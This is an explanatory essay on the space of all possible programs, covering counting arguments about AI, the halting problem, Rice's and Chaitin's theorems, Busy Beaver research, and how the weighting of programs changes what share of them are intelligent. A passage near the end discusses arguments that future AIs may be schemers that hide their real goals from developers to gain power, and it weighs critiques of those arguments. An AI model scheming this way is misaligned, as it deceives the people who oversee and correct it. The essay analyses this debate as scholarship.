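# The space of all possible programs and what its size implies for artificial intelligence

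## What is program space, and what has been argued from its size?

Program space is the set of all programs that could be written in a given programming language. Each program spells out an algorithm, a step-by-step method of computation, for a machine to follow. The set includes spreadsheets, games, viruses and every artificial intelligence that could run on a computer, built or not. Writers on the future of AI have drawn opposite forecasts from its enormous size. Some infer that an algorithm far better than today's may remain undiscovered, and that finding it could bring sudden progress. Others infer that nobody could ever find such an algorithm.

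### Programs as strings of symbols

A program is a finite string of symbols, each of which a computer stores as a few bits (0s and 1s). A string of bits also represents a whole number in binary, so every program has a number, and one could in principle list them all in order. Zenil (2021), in *A Computable Piece of Uncomputable Art whose Expansion May Explain the Universe*, did this for very small programs, sorting them by size, an order that would eventually reach any given program, including Microsoft Windows and Angry Birds. Programs have no maximum length, so the list is infinite in the same way as the whole numbers, with a definite next item after each one.

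A string needs a machine to run it. The relevant one here is the universal machine, a computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. Alan Turing described it in 1936. He started with the Turing machine, a simple device that moves along a tape, reads and writes one symbol at a time, and changes its behaviour according to what it reads. He proved that one such machine can read a description of any other and carry out the same computation. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory. Zenil points out that there is therefore only one space of software, with many ways of listing it. The same computations appear somewhere in the list for every general-purpose language, though the interesting ones may come much earlier in one list than in another.

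Program length is the number of bits needed to write a program in a fixed language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The first million digits of π have a low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program computes them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Switching to another language changes the complexity by less than a constant, because a translator of fixed length can be put in front of the program. If C₁(s) and C₂(s) are the complexities of the same data s in two languages, then |C₁(s) − C₂(s)| < c, where c does not depend on s.

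A program's length is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to run, since even a two-line loop can run forever. AI researchers usually count the FLOP needed to train or run a system, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers.

The size of program space matters for artificial intelligence only if a program can be intelligent. Philosophers call this assumption functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does with its inputs and internal states, not on what it is made of. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) reaches it from materialism, arguing that if minds are physical, then accurate simulations of human and animal minds are possible, and such simulations are programs. Yampolskiy therefore treats the space of minds as the part of program space containing programs that show intelligence when run on a suitable machine.

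Functionalists often go further and hold that a simulated brain would have experiences and a will of its own. Arguments about the size of program space require only that some program would behave as an intelligent being does, answering the questions and solving the problems that such a being can. Today's AI systems are already in program space. A neural network is a program whose details are numerical weights, and Andrej Karpathy, in *Software 2.0*, described training as a search through a continuous subset of program space, which the network's designers define in advance when they choose its architecture.

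### Counting the strings

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, because each bit has two possible values. Each added bit doubles the number, so ten bits give 1,024 strings and a hundred give more than 10³⁰.

The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt used this growth to make an argument about AI in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing"; Husfeldt, 2015). The article reviews *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of machines far cleverer than people. Husfeldt considers one of the smallest useful programs, which displays a greeting. In Lisp, a programming language from the early days of AI research, it is written `(print "Hello, world!")`. The program has 23 characters, so with an alphabet of 128 characters it is one of 128²³, or about 3 × 10⁴⁸, strings of that length.

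Suppose a computer searches for it blindly, checking 10⁹ strings a second with no information about which are promising. The times below are calculated from these figures.

| Length in characters | Number of strings | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 34 seconds |
| 8 | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 37,000 years |
| 12 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 610 million years |
| 13 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 78 billion years |
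| 23 | 2.9 × 10⁴⁸ | 9 × 10³¹ years |

A computer that had started at the Big Bang, about 14 billion years ago, would have covered less than a fifth of the strings of length 13. More hardware would help little, since a million such computers working together could only search strings not quite three characters longer.

The calculation underestimates the work of a blind search because it allows only one operation per string, while a real search would have to run every candidate to see what it does. It also slightly overestimates the work by counting only one correct string. Several strings of 23 characters would be correct, since common versions of Lisp also accept "write" or "princ" in place of "print". A few extra correct strings make no difference against 10⁴⁸, but nobody knows how many programs would be intelligent, and that number could matter a great deal.

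### Three libraries

Husfeldt's title alludes to "The Library of Babel", a story Jorge Luis Borges published in 1941. The story's library holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page, about 80 characters to a line, and an alphabet of 25 symbols. At 80 characters a line, each book has 1,312,000 characters, and there are 25^1,312,000 books. They include *Hamlet*, every version of *Hamlet* with one misprint, the library's true catalogue, and an immense number of false catalogues, but nearly all the rest are gibberish. Each book carries about 6.1 million bits, so there are as many possible files of only about 760 kilobytes as there are books in the library.

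Putting the library's books in alphabetical order would not help a reader find one, because the directions to each book would be as long as the book itself. In *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2015) explains that the reader would need the book's first letter to choose among 25 buildings, the second letter to choose the floor, and so on to the last character. Anyone with a word processor has the whole library at hand in the same sense, and the hard part is knowing what to type.

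In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995) extended the picture to biology. His Library of Mendel is the set of all possible genomes, written in the four letters of DNA. He capitalised two ordinary words to describe such sets. "Vast" means "Very-much-more-than-astronomically" large, as *The library of possible proteins is beyond vast* (2023) quotes him. The number of elementary particles, or of nanoseconds since the Big Bang, is negligible beside a Vast number. "Vanishing" is the counterpart for proportions too small to notice by the same standard.

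Dennett observes that the grammatical English books in Babel are both Vast in number and a Vanishing share of the whole. The same is true of the readable books among the grammatical ones, and of the books about people named Charles among those. Adding more descriptions never narrows the set to the books that exist, which are huge in number but not Vast, and are set apart by the history of who wrote them. Similarly, most possible genomes never came about because nothing ever got near them, and no law of nature was needed to exclude them. Dennett therefore proposed asking how accessible an organism is from some actual starting point, instead of whether it is possible in principle.

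Husfeldt's Library of Turing is the equivalent for software. Every volume holds a text that a computer in the room will try to run as a program. Most do nothing useful, and many crash the machine. One volume contains the "Hello, world!" program, and another nearby contains only "Etaoin shrdlu", which is not valid Lisp. Other volumes contain Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program that kept up a conversation by rearranging the user's sentences, and IBM's quiz-playing Watson. If functionalism is true, some volume also describes Einstein's brain, and its program would answer a question about Brahms or the Riemann hypothesis as Einstein would have.

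### Two opposite conclusions

No known limit on what programs can do is close to human ability, so a far better algorithm may exist that nobody has written yet. Husfeldt, though a sceptic about AI risk, gives a good argument for this. If program space held nothing much better than Einstein's brain, then Einstein was about as clever as logic allows, and evolution on one planet had found the ultimate problem-solving device in a few million generations. Husfeldt finds this unlikely, and smug. His argument relies on plausibility and is not a proof, but the contrary view requires a remarkable coincidence.

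Other versions of the argument rely more on the number of possible minds. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would be catastrophic, considered all minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. As Gyges quotes him in *Counting Arguments and AI*, any claim that at least one of these minds has some property has "two to the trillionth power chances to be true." Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the milder, sound point that a claim about all possible AIs is much more dubious than a claim about at least one. But a number of chances is not a probability. There are infinitely many even numbers above 2, for example, and none of them is prime. A large space makes it easier to believe that a mind with some property exists when nothing rules that property out, but we can't learn from the size alone whether anything does.

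In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) infer that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones, since humans can perform only a limited number of cognitive algorithms. This does not follow, because what counts as "most" of an infinite list depends on how one orders or weights the items. One of Yampolskiy's own proofs that there are infinitely many minds illustrates the problem. He takes a single mind and makes new ones by adding a delay after every step of its computation, of one nanosecond for the first new mind, two for the second, and so on. The same method gives every human mind infinitely many slower versions.

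Some forecasts also rely on the existence of better algorithms. One premise of *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* is that some algorithms have vastly more "optimization power" than others. The paper then describes a program that searches part of the space, turns itself into any better algorithm it finds, and searches again. The claim is only that such a program is possible for some search spaces. How fast the program would improve depends on where the good algorithms lie in relation to one another, which their existence alone does not determine.

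The opposite conclusion is that the space is too large for such an algorithm ever to be found. Husfeldt grants that the superior program, which he calls a monster, exists somewhere in the library of programs. But he rejects the idea that a computer is bound to find it by searching the library in order, with only the time needed in doubt. He argues from the "Hello, world!" arithmetic that the stars would have gone out, or there would be no protons left to build computers with, long before blind search reached a program of any interest. He doesn't expect much from cleverer methods either. For many computational problems, he writes, a generation of serious research has found nothing better than exhaustive search, and the library has no shelf marks or maps to guide one. On this view, one can accept functionalism and still be unconcerned about superintelligence. Husfeldt admits that he may be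 wrong, and that he is betting the future of civilisation on the difficulty of a problem he cannot define. Häggström replied in the same year that the library has structure which a search could exploit, as evolution did.

Van Rooij and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 about systems that learn from data. In Gyges's summary, they estimate that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations, and they claim to prove that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. Gyges objects that the same reasoning would rule out phone autocorrect.

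Gyges calls these counting arguments and traces the pattern to creationists, who count the possible proteins, note how few of them work, and conclude that nature could not have found one by chance. This wrongly assumes that nature draws proteins at random. Gyges finds the same fault in the pessimists' claim that AI will almost certainly turn out hostile because most possible goals are hostile to human beings. He may be unfair to the pessimists, who do not rely on that count alone, but his criticism of the random draw is valid either way.

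The number of possible proteins is also a poor guide to how hard it is to find one that works. There are 20¹⁰⁰⁰ possible chains of 1,000 amino acids, a Vast number, but *The library of possible proteins is beyond vast* points out that life on Earth had working proteins in less than a billion years. Either working proteins are more common than the count suggests, or evolution searches far better than chance, or both.

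### Questions that the size of the space does not settle

Both conclusions conflate several questions: whether an intelligent program exists, how common such programs are, how small they can be and how little compute they can need, how hard they are to find, and whether finding one would be sudden. Answering one leaves the others largely open.

Whether a program with a given ability exists doesn't depend on whether anyone searches for it. Mathematicians sometimes prove that an object exists even when computing it is infeasible. The human brain is the best evidence that intelligent programs exist. For a functionalist, it proves that programs of human ability exist, but it leaves open how far programs can exceed that level.

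"How common are intelligent programs?" can be a question about their number or about their share of all programs. The number can be huge even when the share is tiny, a combination captured by Dennett's phrase "Vast but Vanishing". The share also depends on the programming language and the maximum program length. Once these are fixed, the share gives the odds of success only for blind search.

A program's length does not determine how much computation it needs. A few lines of code can try every possible answer to a puzzle and test each one, and, as Yampolskiy notes, a mind with infinite resources could solve any problem that way. On real computers, the method is too slow to be useful for most sizeable problems. A simulated brain would be a very long program, because it would have to include all the brain's connections, but a large enough computer could perhaps run it at a tolerable speed.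 Biologists have had a map of these connections for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since the mid-1980s.

How hard a program is to find depends on where the searcher starts and what the searcher knows. A beginner can write "Hello, world!" in a first lesson, although no computer could find it by blind search. Programmers and evolution both use guided search, which draws on feedback or prior knowledge to choose what to try next. Gyges gives the example of the proteins in the eye that detect red and green light. They are about 96% alike, so a green detector that would be extremely unlikely to arise from scratch is only a few changes away from a red one.

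How suddenly a far better algorithm would appear depends on the size of the steps leading to it. Evolution produced an intelligent system through hundreds of millions of years of small changes to nervous systems that already worked, with no leap in any single generation. A far better algorithm might also be reached through a series of modest improvements, in which case it would not surprise anyone who had followed them. It would be a surprise only if the programs just short of it were little better than those already in use, or if someone skipped the intermediate programs.

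## What can be proved about programs that nobody has studied?

People have read or run only a tiny part of program space. Logicians have proved that no method can work out from its text what any given program does. Such a method would make the rest of the space much easier to search, because it could pick out the good programs without running them. The theorems do not prove the much stronger claim, which writers often draw from them, that unexamined programs are unknowable. Researchers on the Busy Beaver problem have tried for decades to analyse every program of a given small size, and their results indicate how much people can find out in practice.

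### Turing's halting problem

One of the simplest questions about a program is whether it ever stops. Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. But a program that is still running after a week might stop in the next minute or never, and running it longer may not show which.

Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every program. Suppose, to the contrary, that someone has written a checker that takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always reports correctly whether the program would stop on that input. A programmer could then build the checker into another program. Call it Contrary:

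1. Contrary receives the text of some program.
2. It uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if the checker reports that it will stop, and it stops if the checker reports that it will loop forever. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker is right about every program.

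For each checker, the argument produces a program on which that checker fails. No program makes every checker fail, because for any given program, either the checker that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is right. Logicians call the halting problem undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can answer all of its infinitely many questions, and the term never applies to a single question. Quanta Magazine (2025) says that in some cases no method will work, which is true only of methods that must also prove their answers from a fixed set of axioms.

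### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about halting to the other properties of what a program computes. He proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its outputs for given inputs have a particular property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Such properties include sorting lists correctly, playing perfect chess and ever printing the word "Brahms".

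The proof shows that a procedure that could answer any such question for every program could also be used to tell whether any program stops. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program sorts lists correctly. To test whether a program P stops on an input x, a programmer could write a combined program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then sorts the user's list. The combined program sorts correctly only if P stops, because otherwise it never reaches the sorting step. Checking the combined program would therefore show whether P stops, and Turing proved that no procedure can always determine that. The same argument works for any other property that an endless loop lacks. If an endless loop has the property, as it does with "never prints 'Brahms'", the argument works for the opposite property.

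If a program's intelligence depends only on which answers it gives to which questions, Rice's theorem applies, and no procedure can divide all programs into the intelligent and the rest. However, the theorem does not cover what a program does within a time limit, and a program that needed longer than a human lifetime for each answer would be of little use anyway. Whether a program answers at least 900 of 1,000 given questions correctly, in at most an hour each, is decidable, since running it for at most 1,000 hours will settle the matter. But such a test covers only the questions in it, and a program that passes might do anything on the next one. Testing can't provide a guarantee for every possible input, and Rice's theorem means that no other procedure will always provide one.

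### Chaitin's theorem

Writing a shorter program with the same output proves that a program is not the shortest one. In the early 1970s, Gregory Chaitin showed that proving a program is the shortest is almost always impossible. His theorem concerns formal theories, which consist of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check any proof. A computer can therefore also list all of a theory's proofs. The length of a theory here means the length of a program that lists them.

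Chaitin's theorem is that a theory which proves no falsehoods cannot prove any program much longer than itself to be the shortest for its output. The argument uses a program S that searches the theory's proofs for one showing that some program p, longer than S, is the shortest for its output. If S finds such a proof, it runs p and prints whatever p prints. S would then be a shorter program with the same output as p, so the theory would have proved a falsehood. A theory that proves only truths therefore contains no such proof. S consists of the theory and a fixed amount of other code, so the limit is the length of the theory plus a constant.

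Almost all long strings are nearly incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the string can produce it. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so they can produce fewer than one in 1,024 of the strings of n bits. By Chaitin's theorem, however, no theory can prove that a particular string is nearly incompressible if the string is much longer than the theory itself. This rules out a proof that a long AI program is as short as it could be, but the theorem doesn't concern the program's speed.

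### The Busy Beaver function

None of these theorems gives the size at which programs become hard to analyse. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced a way to measure this. He considered Turing machines that have n states and use two symbols, 0 and 1. For each combination of state and symbol, the machine has one instruction, which either halts it or specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A five-state machine has ten instructions with 21 possibilities for each, so there are 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, such machines. Specifying one takes about 44 bits, which is less than seven characters in the alphabet used for Husfeldt's 23-character "Hello, world!" program.

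The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes when started on a tape of zeros. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem. One could run any n-state machine for BB(n) steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never halt. Any number larger than BB(n) would also work, so BB(n) eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute.

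Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits* explains that to establish a Busy Beaver value, researchers have to time every machine that halts and prove that all the others run forever. The proofs are usually the hard part. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) quotes two pessimistic forecasts about the task. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady solved it and published his proof in 1983, but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of BB(5).

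### How BB(5) was proved

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had already found the winning machine in 1989. It halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could rule out that another five-state machine ran longer before halting. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that he said left only 43 machines unsolved, but its roughly 6,000 lines of undocumented code made his claim hard to check. Tristan Stérin started an online collaboration, bbchallenge.org, in 2022, and in the spring of 2024 a contributor known only as mxdys released a complete proof that BB(5) = 47,176,870. The September 2025 paper by Blanchard and colleagues explains the proof for human readers.

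The proof first reduces the number of machines. Many of the 16.7 trillion differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never use. The enumeration therefore starts with a blank table of instructions, runs the machine until it reaches a missing one, and only then branches into the possible ways to fill it in. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

Each of these machines goes through a series of deciders, which are programs that determine whether machines in one family halt and leave the rest undecided. Some deciders run the machine until it halts or detect that it is repeating itself. Most of the others look for a set of situations (combinations of tape contents, position and state) that includes the starting one, includes none in which the machine halts, and that the machine cannot leave. If such a set exists, the machine never halts, whichever of the situations it reaches.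 Similarly, a chess player can tell without following the game that a bishop on a white square will never reach a black one. An improved version of a technique from Georgiev's program settled more than 99.8% of the machines that do not simply loop.

All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before entering an endless loop, so nobody could have discovered the loop by running the machine one step at a time. Another required a formal proof of almost 7,000 lines. The collaboration wrote the whole argument in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step mechanically. Human referees could hardly have been sure that none of the 181 million cases was missing.

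Turing's theorem rules out a universal decider, but the collaboration managed without one by limiting the size of the machines, using a collection of specialised methods, and applying some ingenuity to the last thirteen.

### Six states and Antihydra

There are 25¹², or about 6 × 10¹⁶, six-state machines. The computer in Husfeldt's example, at a billion strings a second, could list them all in less than two years. Working out what they do is much harder. In June 2025 mxdys found one that halts after a number of steps too large to write in ordinary notation. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the number as more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10, where the double arrow denotes a tower of powers. For example, 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. Blanchard and colleagues give a weaker bound that is easier to picture, a tower of twos whose number of levels is a tower of 65,536 twos. No physical computer could run the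 machine to the end, so researchers can follow it only by proving rules that cover enormous numbers of steps at once.

The main obstacle to finding BB(6) is a machine called Antihydra, which researchers singled out in June 2024. The machine in effect updates a number, which starts at 8, and a counter, which starts at 0. In each round, the counter goes up by 2 if the number is even and down by 1 if it is odd. The number is then multiplied by 3/2 and rounded down. The machine halts if the counter ever falls below zero. The first six values of the number are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and 60, and the counter is at 7 when the number reaches 60.

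If even and odd numbers came up at random like heads and tails, the counter would rise by half a point per round on average. Starting from 1,000, its chance of ever falling below zero would be about 1 in 10²⁰⁹. Researchers are therefore confident that Antihydra runs forever, but the numbers are not random, and nobody has proved that the counter never falls below zero. The Collatz problem, open since the 1930s, is difficult in a similar way. The problem is to determine whether every starting number eventually leads to 1 under a similar rule (halve an even number, triple an odd one and add 1). BusyBeaverWiki calls machines with such halting problems Cryptids and lists many others with six states. Nobody can establish BB(6) without determining whether each of these machines halts.

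The list of unsolved six-state machines is shrinking nonetheless. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025), a monthly research bulletin, listed 1,416 in November 2025. *TMBR* (2026) reports that the number had fallen to 797 by the end of September 2026, partly because contributors had begun using AI systems to find proofs. By 30 October it was 608, counting equivalent machines only once.

Some partial results describe a machine's behaviour exactly without settling whether it halts. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built on the Gemini language model. The system found rules for 11 little-studied six-state machines and proved them in the proof assistant Lean. The rules make it possible to skip many steps at a time, and most resemble the Collatz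 rule, but it is still unknown whether any of the 11 machines halts.

Machines with more states can encode famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe one with 25 states that tests every even number above 2 and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It runs forever if and only if Goldbach's 1742 conjecture is true, so determining BB(25) would be at least as hard as settling that conjecture. *TMBR* also lists a preprint by Joseph Shunia with a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. *Measuring Decidability as Related to Busy Beaver Numbers* (2026) gives machines for two lesser-known problems, including whether any prime of the form 2^(2ᵏ) + 1 is larger than 65,537.

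### Machines that set theory cannot settle

A clever proof may still settle whether Antihydra halts. For some other machines, no such proof can exist within the usual axioms of mathematics, a set theory known as ZFC from which nearly all present-day mathematics can be derived.

bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives a short argument that every formal theory that proves only truths has such a blind spot. Let M be a machine that goes through the theory's theorems and halts if it finds the statement "M never halts". If M halted, the statement would be a theorem and therefore true, so M would not halt, which is a contradiction. M therefore never halts, and this also means that the statement is not among the theorems. It is true, and the theory cannot prove it.

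Researchers have built machines of this kind for ZFC. The simplest design goes through all proofs in ZFC and halts if it finds a contradiction, such as a proof that 0 = 1. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent theory capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. The machines have become much smaller, as the following selection from BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* shows.

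| Date | States | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2024 | 643 | Rohan Ridenour |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

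The last three have formal proofs in Rocq (formerly Coq). The instructions for the 215-state machine take about 4,200 bits, or 600 characters, about the length of a short paragraph. The smallest such machine has at least six states, because the proof for BB(5) settled all the machines with five. Aaronson conjectures that 20 states are enough.

Whether a machine can be proved to run forever depends on the choice of axioms. According to theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, a researcher used GPT-6 Astra on 16 November 2026 to find a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, a different set theory from ZFC, is inconsistent. This is not a new record for ZFC, because mathematicians can prove in ZFC that New Foundations is consistent, and hence that the 192-state machine runs forever. Anyone who accepted the consistency of ZFC as an extra axiom could likewise prove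 that the 215-state machine runs forever, but some other machine would run forever without the enlarged theory being enough to prove it.

### What "undecidable" leaves open

Turing and Rice proved that no method can cover every program, always give an answer and never be wrong. Useful methods lack one of these properties. The deciders for five-state machines sometimes give no answer, and so do many tools that programmers use to look for errors. Coq's built-in programming language doesn't cover every program. It accepts only those whose form guarantees that they stop, so it excludes some programs that would also stop.

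Programmers rarely have to analyse a program picked at random. They write programs for a purpose, try to keep them simple enough to understand, and can write a proof alongside the code. Xavier Leroy and colleagues did this for CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor), using the proof assistant Coq to prove that its translations preserve the meaning of the source code. Neural networks are harder to prove things about because nobody chose their weights by hand. But a typical language model performs a fixed number of operations to produce each word or part of a word, so that computation always stops, and Turing's theorem doesn't explain why the network is hard to understand.

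What a program does in its first million steps is always decidable, because one can run it for a million steps. But no general method of prediction is always right and always much faster than running the program. Suppose a checker could always predict, in far less than a million steps, whether a program would stop within a million. A program could then run the checker on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. The same argument works for any large number of steps.

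A short program can behave in complicated ways, but that alone doesn't make it intelligent. Busy Beaver machines are sometimes cited as evidence that tiny programs can have remarkable abilities, but only their running times are remarkable. The five-state champion runs for 47,176,870 steps, and all it produces is a tape with 4,098 ones on it. The six-state record holder would still be running after the stars had burned out, without solving any problem it had been given.

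The theorems also give little support to either of the two forecasts that people base on the size of program space. Chess players recognised strong chess programs by losing to them, without needing a procedure that works for all programs, so Rice's theorem does not establish, as a sceptic might argue, that nobody could recognise a far better algorithm even on finding it. An optimist who argues that the space must contain something extraordinary because nobody can survey all of it is treating ignorance as evidence.

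Having a program's full text, however short, does not guarantee that we know what the program will do. Antihydra's instructions would fit into eight characters, every step follows from the one before, and its behaviour can be described in a few sentences. Hundreds of people have worked on machines of this kind, but nobody can yet prove whether Antihydra will ever stop.

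## How common are intelligent programs?

How common intelligent programs are depends on how much weight each program gets. Program space is infinite, so their share of it is undefined until someone chooses these weights, whereas in a finite collection one could count. Reasonable choices can give answers that differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

### Why a share needs a weighting

In the usual list of whole numbers, half are even. But they can also be listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. Every whole number still appears exactly once, yet only about a third of any long stretch from the start is even. Every program has a number, so reordering the list of programs can change the share of intelligent ones in the same way.

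Giving every program the same weight doesn't work either, because any positive weight would make the total infinite and a weight of zero would make it zero. Any weighting that adds up to 1 has to favour some programs over others.

One solution is to consider only strings of one length. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so each gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and in any given language a definite share of them are intelligent programs. But the share can change with n, and there is no reason to prefer one value of n over another. Including all shorter strings hardly helps, because just over half of the strings of at most n bits have exactly n bits.

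The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, assigns a weight to programs of every length. A program of k bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The language must be designed so that no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1 and lets the machine detect where each program ends. A program's weight is then the chance of getting it by tossing a fair coin for each bit until the machine has a complete program.

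The two weightings agree if the machine ignores everything after the end of the program, because one in 2ᵏ of all n-bit strings begins with a given k-bit program, however large n is. The weightings can differ enormously if the language treats leftover symbols as errors.

### Changing the language

The universal prior still depends on the choice of language. Suppose an intelligent program P takes 1,000 bits in some language, so its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. A designer could make a new language in which the single bit 1 runs P, and a 0 followed by any program of the old language runs that program. The new language can do everything the old one could, and every old program is only one bit longer. But P now takes one bit, so its weight is 1/2, and intelligent programs make up at least half of program space by weight.

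A designer could equally well make intelligent programs rare. A language can be universal even if its programs stop at once unless they begin with 1,000 zeros. In such a language, the intelligent programs have a combined weight of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

As with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a translator limits how much a change of language can matter, a result known as the invariance theorem. If the translator takes c bits, the share of any kind of behaviour can shrink by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. Theorists can often ignore c for very long data, because it is small compared with the length of the shortest program. But Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, point out that the constant is unknown and provably negligible only in the limit of very long data. It can determine whether a single share is large or tiny, since a translator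 of 10,000 bits, little more than a kilobyte, allows the share to differ by a factor of about 10³⁰¹⁰.

One could object that the language with a special instruction for P is rigged, since its definition has to contain all 1,000 bits of P. Using the simplest universal machine instead would still require an arbitrary choice, because machines can be simple in different ways. Of three that Yampolskiy lists, one has the fewest states (two, with 18 symbols), another has the fewest symbols (three, with nine states), and the third, with four states and six symbols, needs only 22 instructions. Ordinary languages differ as well. Zenil notes that a list of programs in a functional language, which builds programs out of mathematical functions, reaches the recursive functions that mathematicians tend to prefer sooner than a list of Turing machines does.

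The universal prior gives a lower limit on the share of programs that are intelligent. If some intelligent program takes k bits in a language, the share in that language is at least 2⁻ᵏ. The share is therefore above zero in every universal language if any intelligent program exists, but the limit can't be calculated without a value for k.

### Claims about the space of minds

Some well-known claims about possible minds do not depend on how common each design is. In "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed surveying what different minds can do and which designs would explain those abilities. According to Yampolskiy, Sloman saw many sharp breaks in this space, and rejected both a smooth continuum and a simple division into things with minds and things without. Examples of different designs are enough to support such a description.

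In 2008, Yudkowsky described mind design space as a huge map on which, as Yampolskiy quotes him, "a tiny little circle contains all humans". That circle lies inside a slightly larger one for all biological life, and other possible minds fill the rest. If the map represents variety, it reasonably illustrates that humans resemble one another in many ways in which other minds could differ. The description gives no weighting over possible minds, so the areas do not represent probabilities, although they are easy to misread that way.

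Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by imagining a mind with a favourite number N. Copying the mind and changing the number to N + 1 gives a different mind, and this can be repeated forever. Minds, like programs in general, are countable, meaning that one could list them in order. The proof is valid if a new favourite number makes a new mind, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how common minds are. Suppose the program without its number takes k bits, and each version adds a code for its own number. The universal prior then gives the infinitely many versions a total weight of at most 2⁻ᵏ, the weight that those k bits would have on their own.

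He also describes human minds as a small subset of constant size in an infinite landscape. As we count further along an infinite list of minds, the share belonging to any finite group shrinks towards zero. But if each mind is given a weight and the weights add up to 1, some finite group must have more than 99% of the weight, because the running total has to pass 0.99 at some point. Human minds could therefore be finite in number and still have most of the weight.

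*Artificial Fun* claims that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones, but it does not specify how to weight those minds. It also does not show that the algorithms other minds could perform and humans cannot are better ones. A mind could run many procedures beyond human ability and still solve problems badly. The choice of weighting could also count against the claim, because under the universal prior the shortest programs that count as minds would have most of the weight, and they might be only just intelligent enough to count.

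A 2024 debate about AI risk raised the same issue. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attacked an argument that future AIs are likely to be schemers, which hide their real goals from their developers to gain power. The argument is that there are more possible schemers than benign AIs, because a schemer could have almost any goal and a benign AI could not. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of this reasoning, which is that a draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys will probably produce an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. That reason can come from the process that makes the draw. Training does not give every possible goal the same weight, as even some of Belrose and Pope's critics accepted. A forecast needs the weighting that the actual process produces, and finding it takes evidence about that process.

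### What turns up among very small programs

In the early 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied what small programs do by examining all 256 elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of black and white cells whose colours are updated simultaneously at each step. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which gives eight possible combinations. A rule assigns a next colour to each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules.

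Many of the 256 rules produce a uniform or repeating pattern, and some produce apparent randomness. In rule 110, a white cell takes the colour of its right-hand neighbour, and a black cell stays black unless both neighbours are black. Matthew Cook proved that this rule is universal, so with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation. His proof also covers the three equivalent rules made by swapping left and right, black and white, or both, which brings the total to 4 of the 256 rules, or 1 in 64. If equivalent rules are counted only once, the share is 1 in 88.

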